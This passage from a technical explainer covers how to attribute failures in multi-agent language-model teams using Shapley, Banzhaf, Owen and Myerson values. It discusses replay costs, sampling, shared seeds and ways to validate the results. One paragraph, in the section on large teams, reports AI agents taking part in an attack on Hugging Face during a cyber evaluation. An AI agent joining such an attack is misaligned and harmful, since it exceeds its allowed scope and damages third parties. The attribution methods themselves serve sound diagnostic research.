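The same numbers show what resampling single steps would miss. The earlier step's effect is 0.91, because resampling it also resamples the later step, whose own effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to more than the total, as Shah reports of the test. The point-of-commitment rule would pick only the later step, even though the two are equally responsible. Shah doesn't compute the pair term, which would be 1 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.49.

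### Reusing coalition estimates

To estimate Shapley values, Shah's software draws random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse. It calculates the uncertainty from how much a step's effect varies between orders. When a coalition comes up again in another order, the software runs it again, because reusing the earlier failure rate would make the effects vary too little and the confidence intervals too narrow.

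Suppose the developer runs each coalition of the coding team 20 times, stores the eight failure rates, and then draws 6,000 random orders from the stored numbers. The planner's effect is 0 in half of the orders and 0.50 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.25. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25/√6000 = 0.003, but the real one is still about 0.06.

But the fault is in the formula, which treats 6,000 uses of the same 160 replays as new evidence. The developer can safely reuse the failure rates if they compute the error from the replays behind each rate, as we did above. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, recommend such reuse for a related problem, dividing the variation in a model's output among its inputs. They estimate the quantity for each subset of inputs once, then reuse it for every input. In their experiments,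 this was more accurate than drawing random orders.

For the coding team, 160 replays with reuse give the planner's value a standard error of 0.063. If the developer instead used the 160 replays on 40 random orders, paired with their reverses and run afresh each time, the standard error would be about 0.085. Without reuse, the developer would need about 1.8 times as many replays to get the same precision.

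Reusing replays makes the errors in the agents' shares related. If the deployed team happens to fail more often in its 20 replays than its true rate, all three shares come out too high. To compare two agents, the developer therefore has to write the difference between their shares as one weighted sum of failure rates and compute the error of that sum.

Sometimes the errors in the failure rates are not independent, for example because the judge model is biased. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) gives a bound that still holds in this case. The squared errors of the n Shapley values sum to at most 2/n times the sum of the squared errors in the coalition values. This is a worst-case bound, and for the coding team with independent errors, it is more than three times the expected sum.

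A developer who can't run every coalition can still get valid error bars. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes a procedure that repeatedly draws a new random coalition and a new random outcome, uses each result for all players at once, and tracks the uncertainty as it goes. Shah's objection doesn't apply because the procedure counts each outcome as new evidence only once.

### Shared random seeds

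Another way to reduce the noise is to run two coalitions with the same seed, the starting value that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. An unlucky draw may then affect both coalitions and cancel out in the comparison.

Matching the replays could about halve the standard error. With 20 independent replays of each team, the difference between the deployed team's failure rate of 0.80 and the rate of 0.70 with a reference tester has a standard error of 0.14. If the replays are perfectly matched, every run that fails with the reference tester also fails with the deployed one. The two teams then differ in only 10% of the runs, and the standard error falls to 0.07. Reaching that with independent replays would take about four times as many.

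Hydari and Iqbal explain when seeds make two runs identical. If two copies of a model have the same text so far, calculate the same probabilities and receive the same random number, they pick the same token. Their texts still match, so the next token matches too, and so on to the end. This argument no longer holds once the texts differ.

Reusing the same random numbers can keep small differences from changing the output. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every possible token its own random number at each position, then picks the token with the highest combined score from its probability and random number. Suppose token A wins over token B when their probabilities are 60% and 40%. If a change in the prompt raises A's probability to 70%, A is sure to win again with the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via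 Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two different models, such as a small and a large version of Llama.

Sharing a seed helps little once a different plan has changed the rest of the conversation. The random number that chose a variable name in one replay may choose a comma in the other, so sharing it no longer makes their outcomes more alike. Swapping the planner changes almost the whole run because the planner acts first. The tester acts late, so the developer can keep the deployed planner's and coder's work up to the tester's first turn and continue from there with each tester. Both runs then share the same early random choices without needing a seed.

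Shared seeds are further limited with hosted models, because, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes, most providers' interfaces either offer no control over the seed or don't keep results the same when their systems change. Trying shared seeds does no harm if the developer uses many different ones. With a single seed, every coalition would look perfectly consistent, but the results would reflect only one random draw. The developer also has to compute the difference for each seed separately and estimate the error from how much these differences vary, because the formulas for independent replays don't apply.

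### Banzhaf weights

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, change the weights instead of reducing the noise. They measure how much each training example contributes to an image classifier's accuracy, which varies with the random seed used in training. Across five seeds, the Shapley rankings of the examples were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.038, compared with 0.856 for the Banzhaf rankings.

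The Banzhaf value of agent i gives every coalition of the other agents the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The Shapley value gives much more weight to the smallest and largest coalitions, so an error in the value of one of them has a large effect. To compare it with the Banzhaf value, Wang and Jia define a safety margin, the smallest total error in the coalition values that could reverse the order of two clearly different players. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any rule that meets Shapley's other conditions, whether or not the shares sum to the total.

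Their formulas give the Banzhaf value a margin almost three times as large as the Shapley value's for ten players, but the same margin for three. In a three-agent team, the difference between two agents' Banzhaf values always equals the difference between their Shapley values, so ranking the agents by Banzhaf value can't be any more stable. Agent teams usually have far fewer members than a training set has examples, so they lose most of the Banzhaf value's advantage.

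If every coalition in a five-agent team gets the same number of replays and is equally noisy, the standard error of a Shapley value is about 31% larger than that of a Banzhaf value. The developer can reduce this gap to about 11% by giving more replays to the coalitions that have more weight in the Shapley values. This follows the same principle as the method Broto and colleagues derive for distributing repeats among subsets.

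Stable rankings can still be inaccurate. When Wang and Jia used Shapley and Banzhaf values to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did better on 8 of 13 datasets and worse on 4.

A developer who uses Banzhaf values gives up a full division of the failure, because the values may not add up to the whole. They equal the Shapley values for the coding team but not for the sales-report team, which has a three-way dividend. The sales-report team's Banzhaf values are 0.375 for the researcher, 0.275 for the analyst and 0.075 for the checker. These sum to 0.725, although the failure rate rose by 0.80. Scaling them up to 0.80 would restore the total, but an agent's shares of wrong answers and of timeouts would then no longer add up to its share of the two combined. The gap can be much wider in larger teams. If a failure occurs only when five deployed agents are all present, each gets a Banzhaf value of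 1/16, and 11/16 of the failure is not assigned to any agent.

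## How many replays does it take, and what can be saved?

The three-agent coding team needed 160 replays, 20 for each of its eight coalitions. Each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions, so a complete test of n agents takes 2ⁿ × tasks × repeats runs. For six agents, 100 tasks and three repeats, this is 64 × 100 × 3 = 19,200 runs, and for ten agents it is 307,200. A developer can reduce the number of runs in several ways, but each gives up some information or adds an assumption.

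### What a complete test costs

Lu and colleagues tested every coalition and recorded the cost in dollars. Each cell below lists the cost of running all coalitions, then the cost of leave-one-out alone. Each figure covers 100 tasks, run once, in all four team layouts (three for improved prompts on BrowseComp-Plus).

| Benchmark | Removal | Model replacement | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 705 / 213 | 912 / 193 | 2,719 / 336 |
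| WorkBench | 145 / 44 | 282 / 53 | 569 / 79 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 4,165 / 1,857 | 6,717 / 2,205 | 4,508 / 1,019 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,354 / 625 | 2,013 / 716 | 2,154 / 503 |

Running everything three times brought the total cost of model replacement on BrowseComp-Plus to about $20,000. That is about $0.73 per run for a research question, compared with $0.015 for an office task on WorkBench. These figures are rough, since other totals in the paper imply that removal on PlanCraft cost about $1,060 instead of $705.

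Most developers could manage with far fewer runs. Suppose the outcome of a single run has a variance of 0.15, close to the coding team's average. In a six-agent team, 300 runs per coalition then give each Shapley value a standard error of about 0.009. With six runs per coalition, each on a randomly chosen task, the standard error is 0.06 for Shapley values and 0.10 for pair terms. Those 384 runs would cost about $280 at the research price and $6 at the office price. They are enough to find an agent with a share of 0.25, but not to rank agents whose shares differ by a few hundredths.

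### Sampling orders

For larger teams, the developer can sample orders of entry at random instead of running every coalition. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) proposed this method for cooperative games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. For each sampled order, the developer runs the team once at the start and again after each swap. An agent's estimated share is its average effect over the sampled orders. With ten agents, each order takes 11 runs and gives one observation per agent.

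How many orders this takes depends on how much an agent's effect varies. In the coding team, the planner's effect is 0 or 0.50 depending on the order, which gives a variance of 0.0625. The two runs that we compare add 0.15 each, for a total of 0.3625. A standard error of 0.06 therefore takes about 0.3625 / 0.06² ≈ 101 orders, whatever the size of the team. If other teams vary as much, the approximate numbers of runs are:

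| Agents | Coalitions | Runs if we test every coalition | Runs if we sample orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 390 | 700 |
| 8 | 256 | 810 | 910 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,980 | 1,110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | more than 1 million | 2,110 |

With up to about eight agents, testing every coalition takes fewer replays than sampling orders of agents, because each run counts towards every agent's share. With more agents, sampling takes fewer replays, and the gap grows with the size of the team. But sampling doesn't give the developer the full table of failure rates. With 20 agents, the sampled orders rarely reach the same mixed team twice, so the developer can't look up how often a particular team fails.

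These numbers rely on a normal approximation. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) points out that the original error bound holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and derives bounds for finite samples. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose text for a language model's prompt, gives a bound of this kind. With M orders and a probability of at least 1 − δ, every player's estimate is within

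B √( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M ) + 2ε

of its true value. For single runs that either fail or succeed, B can be 1, because no swap changes the outcome by more than that. The term 2ε matters only if the developer predicts outcomes instead of measuring them, with predictions that are off by up to ε. Drawing more orders doesn't reduce it.

For ten agents, 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.12, the bound requires 832 orders, or about 9,150 runs. This is eight times as many as in the table, where 0.12 is two standard errors. The bound requires more runs because it covers all ten agents at once and makes no assumption about how much their effects vary.

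Better sampling can lower the number of runs. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues divide the possible observations into groups and sample more from the groups where effects vary most. They report an average gain of around 30%. For an agent team, observations could be grouped by the number of deployed agents already present.

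### Sampling pair terms

Sampling random orders is an inefficient way to estimate the Shapley interaction index. An order gives an observation for a pair only if one agent enters right after the other, which is true of nine of the 45 pairs in a ten-agent team. Each observation also needs an extra run in which the second agent has joined the earlier agents but the first has not. An order therefore takes 20 runs instead of 11 and gives no observation for the other 36 pairs.

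Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rewrite the index so that each run contributes to every pair:

I(i, j) = Σ w(T) · [ f(T) − f(∅) ], summed over all coalitions T.

The weight w(T) depends only on the coalition's size t and on how many of the two agents it contains. Let m(s) = s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!, the weight from the original formula. Then w(T) is m(t − 2) if T contains both agents, −m(t − 1) if it contains one of them, and m(t) if it contains neither. The method runs all the very small and very large coalitions, which are few and carry large weights, and draws the others at random. It divides the result for each randomly drawn coalition by that coalition's probability of being drawn, so the estimate is correct on average.

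Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on 50 film reviews of 14 words each and on 50 images divided into 14 regions. It estimated the Shapley interaction index more accurately than sampling random orders did with the same number of model evaluations. For the Faith-Shap index, an existing regression method did better than this one on the reviews but worse on an artificial game with 30 players. Evaluating a coalition gave its exact value in these tests, but each replay of an agent team adds random error, which a better choice of coalitions can't remove.

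### Swapping only one or two agents

In one comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues got more accurate results when they left out the random part and used only the smallest and largest coalitions. A developer can go further and test only teams close to the deployed one. For ten agents, these are the deployed team, the ten teams with one agent swapped and the 45 with two swapped. These 56 of the 1,024 possible coalitions are enough to calculate every leave-one-out effect and every pair's joint effect when the other eight agents are deployed.

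This joint effect can differ from the interaction index, which is an average. For the sales-report team's researcher and checker, the joint effect is 0.30 and the index is 0.15. The joint effect is arguably more useful to someone who wants to repair the deployed team.

Faults that mask each other are a bigger problem. If three agents each make a mistake that alone would spoil the result, swapping only one or two of them changes nothing. All 56 coalitions would fail equally often, and the developer would find no responsible agent or pair.

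Testing fewer coalitions also doesn't always mean fewer runs for the same precision. Suppose the developer can do 1,024 runs. Dividing them equally among the 56 coalitions gives each pair's joint effect a standard error of about 0.18. Running each of the 1,024 coalitions once gives the interaction index a standard error of about 0.13. The complete test has the smaller error because every run helps to estimate all 45 pair terms, whereas in the smaller test a run with two particular agents swapped helps to estimate only that pair's joint effect.

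Natan, Stern and Kalech (2023), in *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Pathfinding Execution Failures*, used a related shortcut before language-model teams became common. They simulated groups of agents, such as warehouse robots, that move along planned paths. The players in their game are the events in which an agent moves too early or too late, rather than the agents themselves. Natan and colleagues find sets of events whose removal improves the group's performance, keep the sets with at most four events, calculate Shapley values within each, and combine the results.

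With 13 events, this took 1.6 seconds, compared with 36.2 seconds for exact Shapley values and 3.5 seconds for random sampling. Its error was 0.146, slightly lower than random sampling's 0.156. In a separate comparison, raising the limit on repair size from one event to five reduced the average error from 0.376 to 0.107, but the method then took longer than random sampling.

### Leave-one-out against Shapley

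Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 teams. Lu and colleagues ranked the agents by leave-one-out and by Shapley value and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation varied with the kind of swap, from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal.

The two methods agree under removal partly because both put an agent that the team can't do without, such as the only coder, at the top. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent in every team, the correlation between the two methods' rankings of the other agents was lower by 0.11 on average.

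Leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree most clearly when a team has duplicate agents. The WorkBench team has two agents with the same role and tools for customer records and email. If the developer removes one, the other does its work, so leave-one-out gives both scores near zero. The Shapley value also includes smaller teams, where only one of the two is present and makes a difference. For removal on this benchmark, the correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralized one.

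The choice between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings mattered little when Lu and colleagues used them to change the agents one after another. They averaged the success rate over all steps, which typically gave 0.38. The leave-one-out result was 0.004 lower on average than the Shapley result, and the largest gap was 0.040. This comparison somewhat understates the difference because the average includes the team before any agent is changed and after all are changed, which are the same for every ranking.

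The complete Shapley test used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. The difference was smallest for removal, partly because most of the extra coalitions in a complete test are small teams that use few tokens. But Lu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of runs per coalition, which makes leave-one-out much less precise. A leave-one-out effect compares the results of two teams, while a Shapley value in a six-agent team averages over the results of all 64 coalitions. If all runs are independent and equally noisy, the leave-one-out effect's standard error is 3.7 times that of the Shapley value.

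To match the precision of the complete test, leave-one-out would need about 14 times as many runs of each of its seven teams as the complete test uses per team, or about 50% more runs in total. Leave-one-out needs fewer runs for equal precision only from about eight agents, and with ten it needs a little under half as many. In a small team, a developer with a few hundred runs available should spread them over all coalitions, which also yields the pair terms. Leave-one-out still works well when effects are so large that a few runs reveal them.

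### Grouping agents and following the messages

A developer who knows how a team is organised can use that knowledge to rule out coalitions. To compute the Owen value, the developer first divides the agents into groups, such as departments. The groups enter the team in random order, and each group's members enter one at a time before the next group begins. So while one group is partly deployed, every other group is fully deployed or fully replaced. For 12 agents in four groups of three, this leaves 208 of the 4,096 coalitions.

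Grouping loses detail about faults between groups. Suppose half of the failures come from a mismatch between group A's first agent and group B's first, and the other half from a mismatch between their second agents. The Owen value correctly gives each of the four agents a quarter of the blame. But the same replays would give the same results if the mismatches were between A's first agent and B's second, and between A's second and B's first. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to run teams in which both groups are partly deployed.

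Grouping also changes the shares. Suppose a task succeeds whenever the orchestrator and at least one of four workers are present. The Shapley value gives the orchestrator 4/5 of the credit, because in most orders some worker has entered before it. If the workers form one group, the Owen value gives the orchestrator 1/2 and each worker 1/8. Lu and colleagues used this grouping, and for removal it spread the credit more evenly on three of the four benchmarks. The grouping saved no replays, because every coalition can still occur when the workers form one group and the orchestrator is separate.

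The Myerson value takes into account which agents exchange messages. If a coalition consists of parts that can't reach each other through its own members, we calculate each part's effect separately and add the effects up. In a chain of ten agents where each talks only to its neighbours, just 55 coalitions are connected, so the developer needs 56 failure rates, one for each of these coalitions and one for the all-reference team.

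This works well if the other agents are absent, because then nothing can pass between the separated parts. It may fail if reference agents take their place, because a reference coder still passes on what the deployed planner wrote, and the deployed tester may misread it. The Myerson value would miss this coupling fault because it treats the planner and the tester as separated.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this concern. In the centralized layout, they treated workers as connected only through the orchestrator. When they removed agents, the Myerson and Shapley rankings were identical. When they replaced models or improved prompts, the correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.37 to 1.00 across benchmarks, although noise in these small effects may explain some of the disagreement. Total compute across all layouts fell by only 7% to 17%, because the Myerson value requires evaluating every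 coalition in the other layouts.

### Reusing work that several teams share

*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of work in a team that trades stocks. Three analysts study the news, the price history and the company's finances. Their reports go to three agents that argue for an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook, and a trader then decides whether to buy or sell. The coalition's score is its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

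Seven agents form 128 coalitions, but most can't produce a decision when the missing agents are left out. A working team needs the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. Only 7 × 7 × 1 = 49 coalitions qualify, and Xia and colleagues give the others a score of zero without running them. This cuts the number of agent runs from 448 to 217.

The remaining savings come from storing and reusing outputs. Each of the three analysts runs only once, because no other agent's work affects its report. The news analyst's report, for example, can be used in all 28 working coalitions that include this analyst. Each of the three outlook agents has to run once for each of the seven possible sets of analysts, and the trader once for each of the 49 working coalitions. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 runs of single agents, 84% fewer than 448.

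With reference agents, all 128 coalitions can run, so the developer can't skip any of them. Storing outputs still cuts the number of agent runs by about 80%, from 128 × 7 = 896 to 182. The analysts need 6 runs, one for each version of each agent; the outlook agents need 8 × 6 = 48; and the trader needs 64 × 2 = 128.

Xia and colleagues assume that an agent always gives the same output for the same input, and they set the temperature to zero, but this setting doesn't guarantee identical outputs. If the stored news report happens to be unusually bad, it distorts the result of every coalition that uses it, and the usual error formulas don't capture the resulting error in the Shapley values. The developer can repeat the whole set of 182 runs several times with fresh outputs and calculate the standard error from how much the shares differ between repeats.

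The saving also depends on the order in which the agents act. If only the tester changes, the coding team's replays can start at the tester's first turn, but if the planner changes, the developer has to replay the whole run. After the tester's first report, the coder revises the program and the tester runs it again, so outputs from that point on are rarely reusable.

If the shared beginning comes from the failed run, the replays measure how often the team fails with that run's plan. This helps explain that one failure. But if the plan was unusually poor, the result will understate how much a better tester would help in other runs.

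### Asking a model instead of running the team

It would be far cheaper still to have a language model judge how teams with missing agents would have done, instead of running them. Lu and colleagues did this for BrowseComp-Plus teams at a cost of $22 for all coalitions, compared with $4,165 for actually removing the agents.

The imagined success rates for PlanCraft were usually too high. An error that is the same for every coalition doesn't change the shares, because it cancels when we subtract one rate from another. But the judges often got the order of the coalitions wrong too. For the hybrid PlanCraft team, the rank correlation between imagined and real success rates was between −0.08 and 0.14 for the four models tested. For the independent BrowseComp-Plus team it was about −0.75, so the judges tended to rate the worse coalitions higher. When Lu and colleagues repeated the real removals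 on PlanCraft, the repeats agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.86, which shows how much agreement was possible.

The judges did well when success depended on an obvious rule. In the independent LiveCodeBench team, all four judges recognised that a coalition without the coder fails. On PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues tried giving the judge a detailed list of criteria, letting it revise its answer and taking a majority vote of three answers. None of these consistently improved the results. A developer could use a judge to find coalitions that obviously can't work, but would still need replays to determine who gets a share.

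*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes SLIC, a more structured way to avoid replays. A language model reads the log of one run, starts from the parts of the final answer that earned points, and traces each part back to the agents that supplied it. Suppose one agent found a piece of evidence and another drew a conclusion from it. A third agent reworded the evidence, but the conclusion didn't depend on the new wording. SLIC records that the conclusion needs only the first two agents and gives each of them half of the points it earned.

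The researchers compared SLIC with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, using a team of three agents. Rank agreement here is measured with Kendall's coefficient, which is also 1 for identical rankings.

| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| one overall judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
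| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

SLIC was clearly better than an overall judgement that used the same amount of compute. In a test with four agents, it used 93.3% less compute than exact calculation and had an error of 5.70.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the test used the medical workflow, in which the agents work on separate subproblems, and the researchers left out scoring criteria on which the judge model contradicted itself. If the agents' contributions had been independent, leave-one-out would have matched the Shapley values apart from noise. Its large error therefore suggests that the scoring was still noisy or that some agents could supply the same points. SLIC's mistakes suggest both. It sometimes missed that either of two agents would have been enough, and it sometimes divided penalties unequally when several agents had broken a rule together. Developers most need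 reliable pair terms in these cases.

A log also contains only what the deployed agents did. If the analyst should have asked for a figure's unit and didn't, the log has no message to trace. A replay with a reference analyst that asks would reveal the omission.

### Teams with hundreds of agents

Some incidents involve far larger teams. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cyber evaluation in July and about 700 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The number of possible coalitions among 1,200 agents has 362 digits. Even using only the 101 random orders from above would take about 121,000 runs, each with 1,200 agents.

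If all the agents have the same model, instructions, tools and role, the failure rate depends only on how many of them are deployed versions. Their Shapley values are then equal, and the developer can calculate them from just the failure rates of the deployed team and the all-reference team. Running teams with, say, 0, 300, 600, 900 and 1,200 deployed agents would also show whether the risk rises steadily or appears only above a certain number. If the agents have five different roles, the developer can treat each role as one player, which leaves 32 coalitions.

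Treating several agents as one player can change the division. Suppose a failure occurs whenever a deployed coordinator works with at least one of two identical deployed workers. With three separate players, the coordinator's share is 2/3 and each worker's is 1/6. If the workers count as one player, that player and the coordinator get 1/2 each. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results and report them with the shares.

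Grouping also can't show which of the identical agents did what. One agent may have found a security flaw and told hundreds of others, while another did nothing. Since they started out the same, their roles could be reversed in a new run, so replacing one version of an agent with another gives both the same share. To find out how the failure spread in the original run, the developer has to treat individual messages or actions as the players and replay the run from the points where they occurred.

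## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Two methods can divide the same failure differently. SLIC, which uses one log instead of replaying the run, came close to the exact Shapley values for a medical team but didn't match them. To check a method, researchers compare its values with exact ones, plant a fault and see whether the method finds it, compare its answers with human labels, or repair the agent it identifies and see whether the team improves. These tests detect different errors, and most published versions would not detect a wrong value for a pair of agents.

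### Agreement with exact values

We can check estimates from sampled orders against exact values in a game small enough for exact calculation. Tang and colleagues, who treat single actions as the players, did this for their simulated economies and markets. Four agents each acted at five time steps, which gives 20 actions and about a million subsets. Exact calculation requires simulating every subset, keeping the actions in it and replacing the others with safe ones. They then estimated the same values from random orders and measured the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. With 10 orders, the average similarity was between 0.66 and 0.98, depending on the simulation and the language model. With 1,000 orders, the average was always above 0.99.

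Cosine similarity can be high even when a small share is badly wrong, because the largest values dominate it. The coding team's true shares are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.075. An estimate of 0.30, 0.375 and 0 gives the tester no share, yet its similarity is 0.98. Cosine similarity doesn't measure scale either, so an estimate that doubled every true share would score exactly 1. A developer should therefore also check the largest error in any one share. The main experiments of Tang and colleagues also had far more players, between about 270 and 410 actions per run, which is too many for anyone to compute exact values.

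Measures of agreement between coalition values can mislead in the other direction. When Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash imagine removing agents from the centralized planning team, the success rates it estimated ranked the coalitions well, with a correlation of 0.80. But their squared error was about 13 times that of giving every coalition the true average. Much of this error was a general overestimate, and a constant overestimate cancels out of the shares. Neither figure measures how wrong the shares are, so it is better to compare the shares directly.

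A developer can test the error bars without running any agents. They take the coding team's eight failure rates as the truth, draw 20 random outcomes for each coalition, and calculate the planner's share and its 95% interval. If they repeat this 1,000 times, about 950 of the intervals should contain the planner's true share, 0.25. Fewer than 100 would contain it if the intervals were calculated with the mistaken formula that treats 6,000 uses of the same replays as new evidence.

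A method whose estimates match the exact Shapley values has solved the given failure game correctly, but the developer may still have chosen the wrong game. For example, if the reference coder misreads dates just as the deployed coder does, even the exact values assign the whole failure to the planner.

### Planted faults

Researchers who insert a fault themselves know the cause without relying on any attribution method. Sharma started with payment cases that the simulated agent handled correctly, added message faults, and checked that the merchant lost money as a result. In some cases, one lost or late message caused the loss. In others, two faults were needed together, or either of two faults was enough. The last group had no harmful message faults, and the agent's own decisions caused the loss.

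The table gives the percentage of cases in which a method's first answer was a true cause:

| Method | One fault (169 cases) | Both faults needed (126) | Either fault enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blame the earliest late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 |
| change only the agent's actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
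| find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Repairing one message at a time is leave-one-out, which again misses faults that mask each other.

Each case also contained harmless faults. An earlier version left them out, so a rule that always named the earliest message scored 100%. Sharma checked that the extra faults were harmless both alone and alongside the real ones. A planted test can also give the answer away by placing most faults in similar positions. Each of the 550 synthetic logs in *AgentTrace* (2026) contains one bug, and 60% of the bugs are at the second or third step, so a method can gain accuracy just by favouring early steps.

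Shapley values got a perfect score, but Sharma counts an answer as correct if it names either of the two faulty messages. The values don't show whether both faults were needed to cause the loss or either was enough. In one case, the merchant lost $28.00 because one message about a payment never arrived and another arrived out of order. Repairing either would have prevented the loss, and each message got $14.00. Each would also have got $14.00 if either fault alone had been enough to cause the same loss. The pair term would be +$28.00 if both faults were needed and −$28.00 if either was enough, but Sharma doesn't compute it.

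The smallest set of repairs does differ between these cases, containing one message when both faults are needed to cause the loss and two when either is enough. But it doesn't distinguish a single fault from a pair that fails only together, since one repair is enough in either case. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to stop the loss. Across 320 cases with losses from message faults, repairing the smallest set recovered all the money, and finding that set took 2.3 replays per case. Using Shapley values recovered the same amount but took 280.1 replays per case, while repairing the best single message recovered 82.4% of the money.

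These counts assume Sharma's fixed programs, but language-model agents would need many replays for each repair. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the log reader in *ReCast*. Recovering a planted fault shows that a method can find that kind of fault under those conditions.

### Human labels

In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine Shapley values with causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which events cause which others. They score agent j as

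φ̂ⱼ × (predicted outcome if j had performed normally − actual outcome) × I,

where φ̂ⱼ is the agent's estimated Shapley value and I is an indicator that lets the score count only if the predicted outcome is good enough. A second module looks for the decisive step. They compared the results with the expert labels in Who&When:

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
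|---|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The method clearly improved step attribution, although log readers from 2026 have passed both step figures. It did not clearly improve agent attribution, where Shapley values matter most for our purposes. On the short logs, showing GPT-4o the whole log worked better. On the long logs, the method led by 1.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues kept a tenth of the logs for testing, or about 18, of which about six were long. If the scores come only from these logs, that lead is much less than one log.

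Calculating a Shapley value requires the results of teams in which some agents are different, but a stored log shows only how the deployed team did. Ma and colleagues therefore have to predict the other results from the log instead of getting them from replays. Leaving these Shapley values out lowered agent accuracy on the short logs from 48.5% to 42.1%, so they help in matching the experts, but they could still be far from the values that replays would give.

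The method's "causal graph" also shows why better agreement with labels is weak evidence about causes. Ma and colleagues draw a graph of which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then reverse every arrow. Without the reversal, agent accuracy fell to 40.7%. But in their own example, a data collector passes bad data to an analyst and the analysis fails, so the error travels in the same direction as the data. Reversed arrows may be a good way to search backwards from a failure, but they don't seem to describe what caused it.

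Even perfect labels of this kind can't be used to check a pair term, because each identifies only one agent. For the sales report with the missing unit, a Who&When label would identify only the researcher, whose mistake came first. A method that correctly gives both agents equal shares matches this label half the time if it breaks ties at random, while a rule that always picks the earlier agent matches it every time. Changing the method's pair term from +1 to −1 changes neither match rate.

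If the researcher uses the wrong year and the analyst also makes an arithmetic error, correcting either mistake alone would not save the report. Neither mistake then fits the definition of a decisive error, but the expert must still name one. Letting experts name several agents would help only partly, because they would name the researcher and the analyst whether the failure needed both mistakes or either one alone was enough. They would also have to say which was the case.

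### Repairing the named agent

A developer may care less about labels than about whether the team improves. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs from Who&When, had GPT-4o rewrite the step their method identified as the cause, and ran each team again from there. The teams succeeded in 37.8% of cases, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no change. Since all 50 runs had failed the first time, 15.4% is presumably how often another attempt succeeds by luck.

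This is good evidence that the diagnosis helped, but not that the method found the right step. GPT-4o received a specific description of the problem for the targeted repair, while the control was an untargeted change. A fairer control would give GPT-4o an equally detailed diagnosis of a different step. The repair also tests the whole method, not just the Shapley values.

Lu and colleagues tested the choice of agent more directly, since every ranking drew on the same set of improved prompts. They ranked agents on 100 tasks and measured the improvement on 200 others. When they improved one agent's prompt, the success rate was 44.2% if they chose the agent by the effect of removing it. Choosing by the effect of its new prompt raised the rate to 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. Averaged over one to three improved prompts, the leave-one-out prompt ranking beat the removal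 ranking by 2 to 6 percentage points on every benchmark. In the office-work teams, improving the two agents that the leave-one-out prompt ranking placed highest gave 15 of the 18 points gained by improving all six.

The small gap between 48.0% and 49.1% is weak evidence about which weighting is better. Leave-one-out measures the effect of improving one agent's prompt while the others stay the same. With unlimited data from the same kind of tasks, it would always choose the best single agent to improve. Shapley values can do slightly better in practice because they average over more runs, or by chance. The result also doesn't test whether a share of, for example, 0.25 was right for an agent.

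Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on single actions in their simulated societies. They replaced the 3 or 10 actions with the highest Shapley values with safe ones and measured how much the risk of the crisis fell. With GPT-4o mini as the agents, replacing 10 actions lowered the risk by 45% in the economy and 60% in the market. Replacing the actions picked by the best competing method, a model trained to trace failures, lowered it by 27% and 22%. In the social network the two methods were almost equal, at about 39%.

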